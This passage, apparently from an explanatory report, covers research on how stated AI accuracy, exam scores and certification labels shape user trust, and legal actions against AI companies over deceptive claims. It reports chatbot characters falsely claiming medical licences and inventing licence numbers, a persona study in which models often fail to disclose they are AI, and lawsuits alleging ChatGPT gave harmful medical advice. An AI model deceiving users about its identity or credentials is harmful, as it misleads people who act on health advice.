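That would suggest that experience with the model matters more than its claimed accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With only about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.8 points. People would also agree more often with a better model even if they ignored it, because both would be right more often. Participants working without help were right about 56% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, someone who ignored it would agree with the 60% model on about 51% of faces and with the 90% model on about 55%, a wider gap than the one in the experiment. The false figures had effects of a similar size. Reading "90%" instead of "60%" raised agreement by about four points with the weaker model and three with the stronger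 one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the claim or experience had more influence.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, asked 354 people which period a painting came from and gave them advice that was right about 77% of the time. They described the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate and never revealed the correct answers, so participants could not check the claimed accuracy against results. The researchers analysed what prompted people to change an answer, but did not report whether the 95% group followed the advice more often overall.

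Most of the influences measured in the experiment worked similarly at all three accuracy levels, but the effect of the adviser's confidence differed. People who had read that the advice was 65% or 80% accurate were more likely to act on it when the adviser expressed more confidence. Among those who had read 95%, this effect was not statistically significant. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people who already consider the advice highly accurate pay less attention to how confident it sounds. If so, a high figure could contribute to over-reliance by making users miss an AI's own signs of doubt. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the experiment used only one kind of task.

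A system can also overstate its accuracy through the confidence scores it attaches to individual answers. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time and gave a confidence score with each suggestion. When the scores averaged 70%, participants adopted the AI's suggestions 57% of the time. When the scores averaged 80%, they adopted them 70% of the time and followed more of the wrong ones, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points instead of 11.9. Only 26% of them noticed that the AI was overconfident.

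Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but during practice they told participants that the AI was overconfident, marked each answer and gave an overall score at the end. This time 74% noticed the overconfidence. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their final results were not significantly better.

### When the figure is low, or the description is bad

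Companies rarely advertise a poor score, but Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how people respond to one. Their 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to identify the honest one. Participants then saw an AI's guesses and could adopt them. The researchers chose the guesses so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and told half the participants this score.

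Participants who were not told the AI's accuracy switched to its guess on 22% to 25% of the transcripts, however accurate it was. Disclosing an accuracy of 20% cut switching from 22% to 14%, and disclosing 40% cut it from 24% to 17%. Disclosing 60% made no significant difference. Participants who were not told the accuracy expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, so only the 20% and 40% figures were lower than they expected.

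Disclosure also protected them from bad advice. People with the worst AI ended up about five percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own when they weren't told its accuracy, and about as accurate as before when they were. Some still switched to the answers of an AI that they knew did worse than random guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. Participants clearly relied on the stated accuracy over their own expectations of the AI, but the experiment didn't test whether they would rely on it over experience, because they never learned which of the AI's guesses were right. The figure was also unusually useful because it described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts they were given, which no advertised average can do.

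The expectation of 60% shows that the word "AI" can raise hopes without any further claim. Some studies isolate this effect with a placebo, in which researchers describe an AI that does not exist. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. Some of them believed that an AI was choosing puzzles to suit them, for example by analysing their face through a webcam, but everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty with no help. Those who believed in the AI expected to do better, and afterwards they still thought it had helped them. Their error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who expected no help.

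These participants could see how they did, but not how they would have done without the AI. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a diet or a job interview and is pleased with the result also lacks this comparison, and without it, experience can't correct a claim about the product.

In a second placebo study, even a negative description of the AI did little to lower expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, asked participants to identify letters that flashed up on a screen, and told them that an AI would adapt the task to their stress levels, which it supposedly read from electrodes on their fingers. Some read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. Others read that it was "unreliable" and "risky", and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched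 on. The laboratory analysis covered only 64 people, but an online study with 95 found the same bias.

The laboratory participants also seemed to process the letters somewhat faster when they thought the AI was on, whichever description they had read. In the word puzzles, by contrast, belief in the AI did not significantly affect performance.

It is unclear why "20%" made people cautious in the game-show study while "unreliable" had no effect on expectations here. People may find a number harder to dismiss than an adjective, and the game-show score was about the task at hand, whereas the bad description was about other people's results. The studies also measured different things. Kloft and colleagues' sham AI gave no advice to accept or reject, and participants' optimism might not have led them to follow a wrong answer.

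He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or how well people and system performed together.

### The bar exam

An exam result differs from an accuracy figure because the questions come from a test for people. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400. The company said this was around the top 10% of test takers.

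Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile appeared to be based on February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the usual level. Martínez estimated how the same score would rank against other groups, both overall and on the essays.

| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
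|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

People who passed the exam are the fairest comparison for a customer choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer, because practicing lawyers have passed it. Compared with them, GPT-4 scored close to average overall and poorly on the essays. These estimates come from incomplete data, but they clearly indicate that GPT-4's advertised rank depended heavily on which test-takers it was compared with.

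The claim "passed the bar exam" was true, but it creates a larger problem than any error in the percentile, because passing suggests abilities in a person that a chatbot may lack. Clients can reasonably assume that someone who writes a competent exam answer can also ask about a missing date or recognise a question they are not qualified to answer. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, so a chatbot can do well on it and still advise a tenant without asking which city the tenant lives in. It can also give the general rule that examiners want and invent a court decision to support it.

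Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, but a higher score on the same bar exam would not close the gap between the exam and a real client's question. The speed-dating models had a smaller version of this problem, because their results were true for one set of cases but did not match their performance on another. A bar exam differs from a client's question much more than those sets of cases differed from each other, and the client has no feedback screen showing how well the model performed.

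### Certificates and seals

With a certificate, an outside body vouches for a product alongside the company. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) examined how members of the public respond to such labels, using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A label significantly increased people's stated trust in an AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, but the effect was stronger when the stakes were high.

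That makes sense if people want reassurance most when a mistake could hurt them. It also means that a badly designed label could do the most harm in medicine and law. The interviews suggest how, because participants felt that labels could ease their worries about privacy and data protection but did less to settle doubts about how well the AI performed. A seal on a symptom checker might certify only that the company stores data safely, but a hurried user might take it as a sign that the diagnoses are sound.

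The survey recorded only attitudes and intentions. Its participants could not compare the label with the AI's performance, whereas the speed-dating participants could compare an accuracy figure with a score. Labels are difficult to check this way in any case. A user who finds that 11 of 20 answers are right has strong evidence against "98% accurate", but "certified", "cleared by a regulator" and "developed with doctors" contain no number that those answers could contradict. All three could be true of a product that is wrong almost half the time on the questions this user asks. Such claims may therefore influence users for longer than an accuracy figure would, even users who check the answers.

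## What happens when a chatbot says it is a licensed professional?

A medical licence is also a certificate, which a state grants to people who have completed the required training and exams. Some chatbots claim to hold one, usually in answer to a user's question. The claim may therefore appear nowhere in the company's advertising, and it may not have been written by anyone at the company.

### How a chatbot comes to claim a licence

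The claim starts with a persona, a role that someone assigns to the model. A company can write the persona into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. On platforms such as Character.AI, users write personas that other users can talk to. On Replika and Nomi.AI, users create the characters they talk to. The model then generates text that fits the role, so a "doctor" asked where it trained may describe medical school rather than machine learning.

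Chatbots generate false licence numbers in the same way. Kindroid, a company that runs such characters, told White that when a user asks a physician character for its number, the model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role", much as it would invent a patient's history. The model has no access to the state's register of doctors.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025, revised 2026) measured how often a persona stops a model from mentioning that it is an AI. Diep tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from seven developers including Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Each model was given four professional personas, including a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres. For comparison, Diep also tested each model with no persona and as an ordinary AI assistant.

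Every conversation contained the same four questions, about how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its reliability. None was a direct question about whether it was an AI. Another AI model then checked all 19,200 answers for any direct or indirect acknowledgement of being an AI. Diep's own reading matched its classifications on 168 of 177 answers.

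| Persona | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| none | 99.8% |
| financial adviser | 60.1% |
| small business owner | 34.3% |
| classical musician | 26.5% |
| neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Users who ask only one question about a chatbot's expertise may be less likely to learn that it is an AI. When the neurosurgeon persona was first asked how it had acquired its knowledge, only 3.8% of answers disclosed that it was an AI, compared with an average of about 31% for the three later questions. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, but it also acknowledged uncertainty and limits, so a user checking for overconfidence would not have detected the false credentials.

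Across the four professional personas, individual models acknowledged being an AI between 2.8% and 74.2% of the time, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied by role within the same model, with some models acknowledging it 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and changed the instructions. With the original wording, 22.7% of answers acknowledged that the model was an AI. Telling the model to "always prioritize honesty" raised the rate to 26.2%. A more specific instruction, to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, raised it to 66.6%, closing a little over half of the gap to the near-100% rate without a persona. Results varied widely between models, and for one the rate fell by 8 points.

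Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%. A platform that treats its characters as fiction may therefore get fewer acknowledgements from them, so it is more important that users learn from another source that the characters are fictional.

These rates don't show how often models invent qualifications. An answer with no acknowledgement might have discussed surgery only in general terms. An answer that mentioned being an AI counted as an acknowledgement even if it then stayed in character. Diep also used only one wording for each persona, and the neurosurgeon's was grander than the financial adviser's, so the gap between their rates may have little to do with their professions.

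### Asking for the licence number

Diep's questions were about knowledge and expertise, but in June 2026 Spotlight PA asked chatbots directly about licences. White describes how a reporter tried ten popular companion and role-playing services, either choosing a ready-made doctor or describing one. The reporter listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. When prompted, characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

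The most popular models therefore did better than the role-playing services, but the test can't show whether the models themselves were the reason. Diep's sample included open-weight models from Google and OpenAI, and every model in the sample acknowledged being an AI less often when it had a professional persona. The system prompt and other safeguards around a model may matter as much as who built it.

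Two of the characters made the same false claim under different circumstances. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested that the symptoms could come from depression. It claimed five years of medical practice and gave its licence number as 12345. The Replika character at first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who gives that instruction knows where the claim came from, while someone who finds Dr. Jenna sees a finished character that already has a following.

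### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania began looking for chatbots that claim to be licensed professionals in February 2026, with a task force of 12 employees from its Department of State. On 1 May the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The platform has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters.

According to the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie". Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator said he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help,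 it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

The character also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with the UK's medical regulator. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a license number that the board says is not valid. By mid-April, users had interacted with "Emilie" about 45,500 times.

The board relies on the state's existing Medical Practice Act. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists four ways to break the act's rule against unauthorised practice: practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that suggests authorisation, and otherwise presenting oneself as authorised. A false title may therefore break the rule even if no treatment follows. The act also allows a court to order someone to stop without proof that anyone was injured. The FTC's law on deceptive advertising, by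 contrast, depends on how a claim is likely to affect consumers.

Such a strict rule makes sense because most patients can't test a psychiatrist's competence for themselves, so they rely on the title. In Lee and See's example, strangers trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind their role. This works only if people without the qualification can't use the title. A law that required proof of reliance would also make the state wait until someone had acted on the false claim.

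The company replies that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. It points to notices in each chat that characters are not real people and that everything they say should be treated as fiction, along with warnings not to rely on them for professional advice. According to Dechert, another law firm, the company also argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

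If the court reads the statute as Cooley does, the board doesn't have to prove the point that argument addresses. The fictional setting could still affect whether "Emilie" presented itself as a doctor at all. An actor who plays a surgeon on television uses the title publicly without practising medicine. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) identifies the broader issue in the case as whether a character can cross from role-play into conduct that the law regulates as medicine.

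The comparison with television is limited because viewers don't describe their own symptoms to the actor and get a reply. "Emilie" cast the user as a patient and discussed medication for the depression he had described. According to the petition, however, the investigator had created a character of his own to interact with the others, which helps the company because it makes the exchange look more like a game.

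The court may also have to decide who made the claim. Athni points out in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that the state sued the company and not the user who created "Emilie". That user supplied the persona, but the company's model generated the answers about the licence. The board argues that the company practises medicine by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while presenting itself as a licensed doctor.

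Free speech is another possible defence. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss injury claims against the same company on that ground. The ruling came early in a different kind of case and doesn't bind Pennsylvania's courts.

The state's Shapiro Administration is seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case continues. The suit was still pending in late June 2026, when Cooley wrote that it was too early to say whether the case would lead to many more suits.

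### Laws written for AI

Other states have passed laws that mention AI, which avoids some of the argument over whether an old licensing statute covers a chatbot. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to both a product's advertising and its behavior in use, so it can cover a claim that the chatbot makes only in conversation. The table compares it with five other state laws.

| Law | What it forbids |
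|---|---|
| California AB 489 | AI systems using letters such as MD or RN; interfaces that falsely imply contact with a licensed clinician |
| Oregon HB 2748 | AI systems using the title of nurse or related titles |
| Delaware HB 191 | AI systems using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse"; AI systems practising medicine |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | AI systems presenting themselves as licensed mental or behavioural health professionals |
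| Nevada AB 406 | presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care; offering AI programmed to provide it |
| Illinois HB 1806 | using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals may use it for administrative support |

By November 2026, seven states had laws that Ruder (2026) calls bans in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws are quite different from each other. Tennessee's, as Athni describes it, forbids a false claim and treats violations as deceptive trade practices, so an app that offered supportive conversation without claiming to be a licensed therapist could comply. In Illinois, the same app could break the law by providing therapy, even if it described itself honestly.

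A rule about titles is narrower and leaves people free to use a chatbot they find helpful, but it's also easier to get around. A company could replace "therapist" with "wellness companion" and keep the professional manner. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment, that manner increased people's stated willingness to follow financial advice about as much as an expert label did. A ban on the service prevents this workaround, but it also denies the service to people who understand what they are using and have no affordable alternative.

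The legal risk of calling a chatbot an "AI doctor" depends on the exact wording of the law. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions automatically under an arrangement with Utah, markets its product as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that it is unlicensed and doesn't practise medicine. California's law targets the false impression that a licensed person is replying, and the phrase "AI doctor" may not give users that impression. Delaware's law forbids a nonhuman entity from using the title "doctor" at all, so the phrase seems riskier there.

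Some of these laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national policy of light regulation. The CHATBOT Act, proposed in Congress, would ban AI systems nationwide from impersonating licensed professionals.

### Medical advice without a title

A company can also be accused of unlicensed practice over a chatbot's advice alone. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. He argues that the chatbot went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

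Two other lawsuits make similar accusations. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman who died, who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

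Falsely claiming a medical licence and practising medicine without one are separate wrongs. The false claim is wrong as soon as the chatbot makes it, even if all its advice is sound. Whether the chatbot is practising medicine depends on what it does for a particular person, whatever it calls itself. Cooley expects regulators to treat general tips on managing stress differently from a chatbot that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. By that standard, explaining why people shouldn't stop epilepsy drugs suddenly is information, while a schedule for reducing one patient's dose looks like treatment.

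Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie" and the suits against OpenAI also require different proof. Pennsylvania can ask a court to stop a false claim even if nobody believed it. People who seek compensation for an injury generally have to show that the advice contributed to it, and therefore that someone followed the advice. Reliance therefore matters far more in the suits against OpenAI.

Treating chatbot advice as medical practice would target the bad advice that injures people when they follow it. But almost any useful answer about someone's symptoms is specific to that person, so a strict rule could push companies to replace helpful answers with "see a doctor", including for people who can't easily see one. A rule about titles avoids this problem but would do nothing about a dangerous dosing schedule from a chatbot that had never claimed to be a doctor.

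### Do users believe the claim?

The strongest evidence that chatbots claim to be licensed comes from Pennsylvania's investigator and Spotlight PA's reporter, who were both testing the software and knew it wasn't licensed. The character "Emilie" was popular, with 45,500 interactions, but that count doesn't show how many people were involved or what they believed. Diep measured only the models' answers, not their effect on users.

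Complaints to the state are also weak evidence of how many people are fooled. White (2026) reports in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* that Pennsylvania's hotline for unlicensed practice by chatbots had received 18 complaints between February and early May. The number could be low because few people were fooled, or because people who believe they are talking to a licensed psychiatrist have no reason to report the chatbot.

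Many users surely understand the fiction, particularly those who wrote it, but others may hold less settled beliefs. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 student users of Replika. Many used it as a therapist as well as a friend, and many held conflicting beliefs about it, calling it a machine, an intelligence and a human. The survey didn't ask about licences, and lonely students on one app may differ from people who search for a psychiatrist on another. Still, the results suggest that not everyone who opens a companion app has a clear idea of what is replying.

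Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced users take in the disclaimers, because people often bring their symptoms to AI models much as they do to search engines. Her comment is a professional impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests one way users could stop treating the chatbot as fiction. Someone might start talking to a pretend doctor for fun and then mention real chest pain.

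Users could believe the claim in two ways. Some might think that a human clinician is typing. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, participants found a human nurse's advice more credible than an "AI nurse's", which suggests that this belief could matter. Other users might know that they are talking to an AI but think that the state has approved it. This is understandable, since Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions and has agreed terms with ElizaChat, a mental health app. Participants in the same experiment found the "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT, so a medical title alone may add little credibility for these users. However, participants weren't told that the AI nurse held a licence.

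A reminder that the character is an AI would correct only the belief that a human is typing. Users who know it is an AI but think an AI can hold a medical licence would need to be told that this one has no licence.

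## When is a company's claim about its AI unlawful deception?

Pennsylvania can sue over "Emilie" because its law allows only licensed people to practise medicine. No law sets a standard that companies must meet before using phrases such as "98% accurate", so people who challenge such claims usually turn to general laws against deceiving consumers. The main federal one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and has no special provision for AI.

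The agency explained how it applies the ban in a 1983 letter to Congress, known as the Policy Statement on Deception. In it, the FTC (1983) drew three conditions from earlier cases:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

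The agency repeated this test in a later policy statement, published in the Federal Register (2016). Its case against DoNotPay, maker of the "robot lawyer", shows how each condition applies to an AI product.

### What DoNotPay promised

Since 2019, DoNotPay has sold an online subscription for help with problems such as parking tickets, rebates and small claims. It cost $36 every two months during the periods the FTC examined. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said customers could use it to sue anyone at the press of a button. It promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment and "perfectly valid" legal documents. Its website also displayed a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the product favourably with human lawyers. It came from a high-school student's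 opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website for young people.

According to the FTC, the service did much less than this. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions but gave the same irrelevant reply to each one. It generated a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failing to settle could be costly. A lawyer would at least ask when and where the assault happened, because the answers affect the deadline for suing and the choice of court. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, which the FTC alleged it could not do.

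DoNotPay settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

### How would a reasonable customer understand the claim?

The FTC has to show only that a claim was likely to mislead, not that it actually misled a customer. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. The FTC can often work out the meaning of an implied claim from the advertisement as a whole, but it sometimes needs surveys or expert testimony about how people understand the advertisement.

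DoNotPay called its service a "robot lawyer", an occupation whose duties customers had to infer for themselves. The FTC alleged that the company told customers in its advertising, expressly or by implication, that the service would apply the relevant law to their circumstances. It also alleged that customers would expect the service to watch for complications such as filing deadlines and limits on compensation.

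A company isn't liable for every strange misreading of its claims, such as the FTC's example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Similarly, DoNotPay would not be liable because a few people pictured a physical robot in court. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and an advertisement with one true meaning and one false one can still break the law. DoNotPay therefore could not have defended itself just by showing that most subscribers expected a form-filling service.

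Whether a claim is deceptive also depends on its intended audience. The FTC judges advertising for a cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. It judges advertising aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The FTC would presumably hold claims about an "AI therapist" to a stricter standard if the product were marketed to people in distress than if it were marketed to hospital managers.

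The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from it. In an old case, the label on Listerine mouthwash placed a line about killing millions of germs directly before one about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together the lines implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds, whatever each meant alone. In DoNotPay's advertising, "robot lawyer" might have passed for a joke on its own, but it suggested a replacement for a lawyer when it appeared with "ironclad" letters, a newspaper's apparent endorsement and offers of legal expertise. Accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct such an impression.

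### Why the FTC doesn't have to measure reliance

Materiality is the condition most closely related to the experiments on reliance, but the FTC seldom needs an experiment to prove it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because, as the Supreme Court has reasoned, a business would not normally pay to advertise something it thought consumers didn't care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the company intended to make. It also generally treats claims about health, safety or a product's central purpose as material, and whether a legal service can do legal work is plainly central to its purpose.

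A claim can be material without affecting how much users rely on a product's advice. A customer might subscribe because of the words "robot lawyer" and then read every letter sceptically, and the claim would still be material because it influenced the purchase. A claim can also be material because it affects what people do with a product after buying it. The FTC's example is a case against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. Sending a defective legal letter on a chatbot's advice would seem to count for the same reason.

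Companies can offer evidence against the presumption. A company that sold an "AI nurse" might cite Landrum and colleagues' experiment, in which that label made advice no more credible than ChatGPT's. This would be a weak defence because the experiment didn't test whether the label would persuade anyone to buy the product. The company would also have to explain why it chose the label.

Researchers have hardly tested whether a chatbot's title makes people follow its bad advice, so the FTC would struggle to win if it had to prove this. The presumption lets the FTC act without that proof, so a successful case is not evidence that a credential claim changed how much people relied on the advice.

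Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that DoNotPay's customers had wasted their money and had probably also relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective court filings. The complaint gives some support for this, since subscribers had complained of documents that were not fit for use. It doesn't estimate how many people used such documents or what they lost as a result.

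### Evidence has to come before the advertisement

A claim can be unlawful even if nobody proves it false. When a company makes an objective claim about its product, customers assume it has evidence for the claim. If it has none, the advertisement misleads them about the evidence, even if the claim is true. The evidence a company must have before it makes a factual claim is called substantiation. For example, if a company advertises that its contract checker finds 95% of errors but has never tested it, the advertisement is deceptive even if a later study finds that the true figure is 96%.

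DoNotPay had very little evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested this. Its employees had not checked the quality of the documents and advice from most of its legal features, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. The service used chatbot software connected to ChatGPT, and nobody had trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current body of US law.

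The charges reflect the difference between a false claim and an untested one. The FTC accused DoNotPay of making false claims about the website checker and about features that subscribers could not use. It described the broader claim, that the service worked like a human lawyer, as false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The lack of testing was enough to support that charge, so the FTC didn't have to compare the chatbot with lawyers itself.

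Substantiation matters most when customers can't judge quality for themselves. The FTC is more cautious about suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers need repeat customers and so have little reason to lie. DoNotPay's subscription was fairly cheap, but a customer might not discover a flaw in a residential lease until a dispute arose years later.

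### The DoNotPay order

The FTC announced the case in September 2024, and its commissioners voted 5-0 to approve the final order in January 2025. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

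The ban covers any online DoNotPay product that supposedly provides a professional service, whether in law or in other fields such as medicine, psychology and accounting. The order normally lasts 20 years.

The evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. This standard is hard to meet with exam results. A chatbot's bar exam score, for example, would probably not support a claim about its demand letters.

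The required email told customers that the FTC considered some of the advertising false and poorly supported, and that DoNotPay had agreed to change it. It didn't advise anyone to have an existing contract or letter checked, so someone still relying on a faulty document could have read the email as news about advertising and done nothing.

Two organisations asked the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted DoNotPay to warn users clearly that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after the company released a product. The FTC declined both requests in its replies (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025), arguing that the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the deception it had alleged. This is reasonable for future advertising, but the ban does nothing for a customer who gets bad advice from a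 product whose advertising makes only modest claims.

### "98 percent" and 53 percent

An accuracy figure is less open to interpretation than a title. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing.

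Over 200 articles, a tool that was right 98% of the time would make about four mistakes, and one that was right 53% of the time would make about 94. An editor using the tool would still have trouble noticing the difference, because people use such tools when they don't know who wrote the text.

Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model behind it could classify only academic writing effectively. The tool may therefore have done better on student essays than on the blog posts many customers wanted to check.

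Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, compared Workado's AI detection tool to a coin toss, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reports that the company also had to tell customers about the settlement in a letter the FTC drafted. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

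The FTC used the same approach in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had no gender or racial bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the first claim, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus software-made variants of those images. A customer could not have checked either claim by looking at the product.

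### Rytr and tools that other people could misuse

DoNotPay, Workado and IntelliVision all made claims about their own products. The FTC tried to go further with Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. A subscriber could enter a few words about a product and get a review containing details the subscriber had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving subscribers the means to deceive consumers, but not of lying about what the tool could do.

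Most commissioners believed the feature had little or no legitimate use. If a subscriber posted a review full of invented details, it would almost certainly misinform readers. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. A real customer could use the feature to draft an honest review, and the dissenters objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what its users might do.

On the same day, Ferguson voted for the complaint against DoNotPay and against the one against Rytr. In the DoNotPay case, he argued that the agency was holding AI companies to the same standards as every other industry, and that Congress had given it no power to regulate AI as such.

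In December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision doesn't bind courts, and a future commission could revive the original argument. For now, the FTC's position is that selling a tool that could be misused is not in itself deception.

The distinction is useful for credential claims. Like DoNotPay, a company that advertises its chatbot as a doctor makes the claim itself. A company is closer to Rytr if its general chatbot will play a doctor when a user asks. Character.AI, whose users write the characters, falls somewhere between the two.

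### A claimed error rate in Texas

States have their own consumer protection laws, and Texas used one against Pieces Technologies in 2024. The Dallas company sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had stated the rate accurately. The settlement included no fine.

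An error rate this low is difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were one in 10,000, ten times worse than advertised, a test of 5,000 summaries would still find no such errors about 60% of the time. The measured rate also depends on what counts as "severe", since a narrower definition produces a lower rate from the same summaries.

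The Texas settlement required Pieces, if it advertised such figures, either to explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or to have an independent auditor check them. The FTC's order against DoNotPay controls which claims the company may make, while the Texas settlement also gives buyers information to judge a claim. Hospitals can use this information better than most consumers because they employ people who can question a definition or inspect a test.

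### Arizona and the other cases against OpenAI

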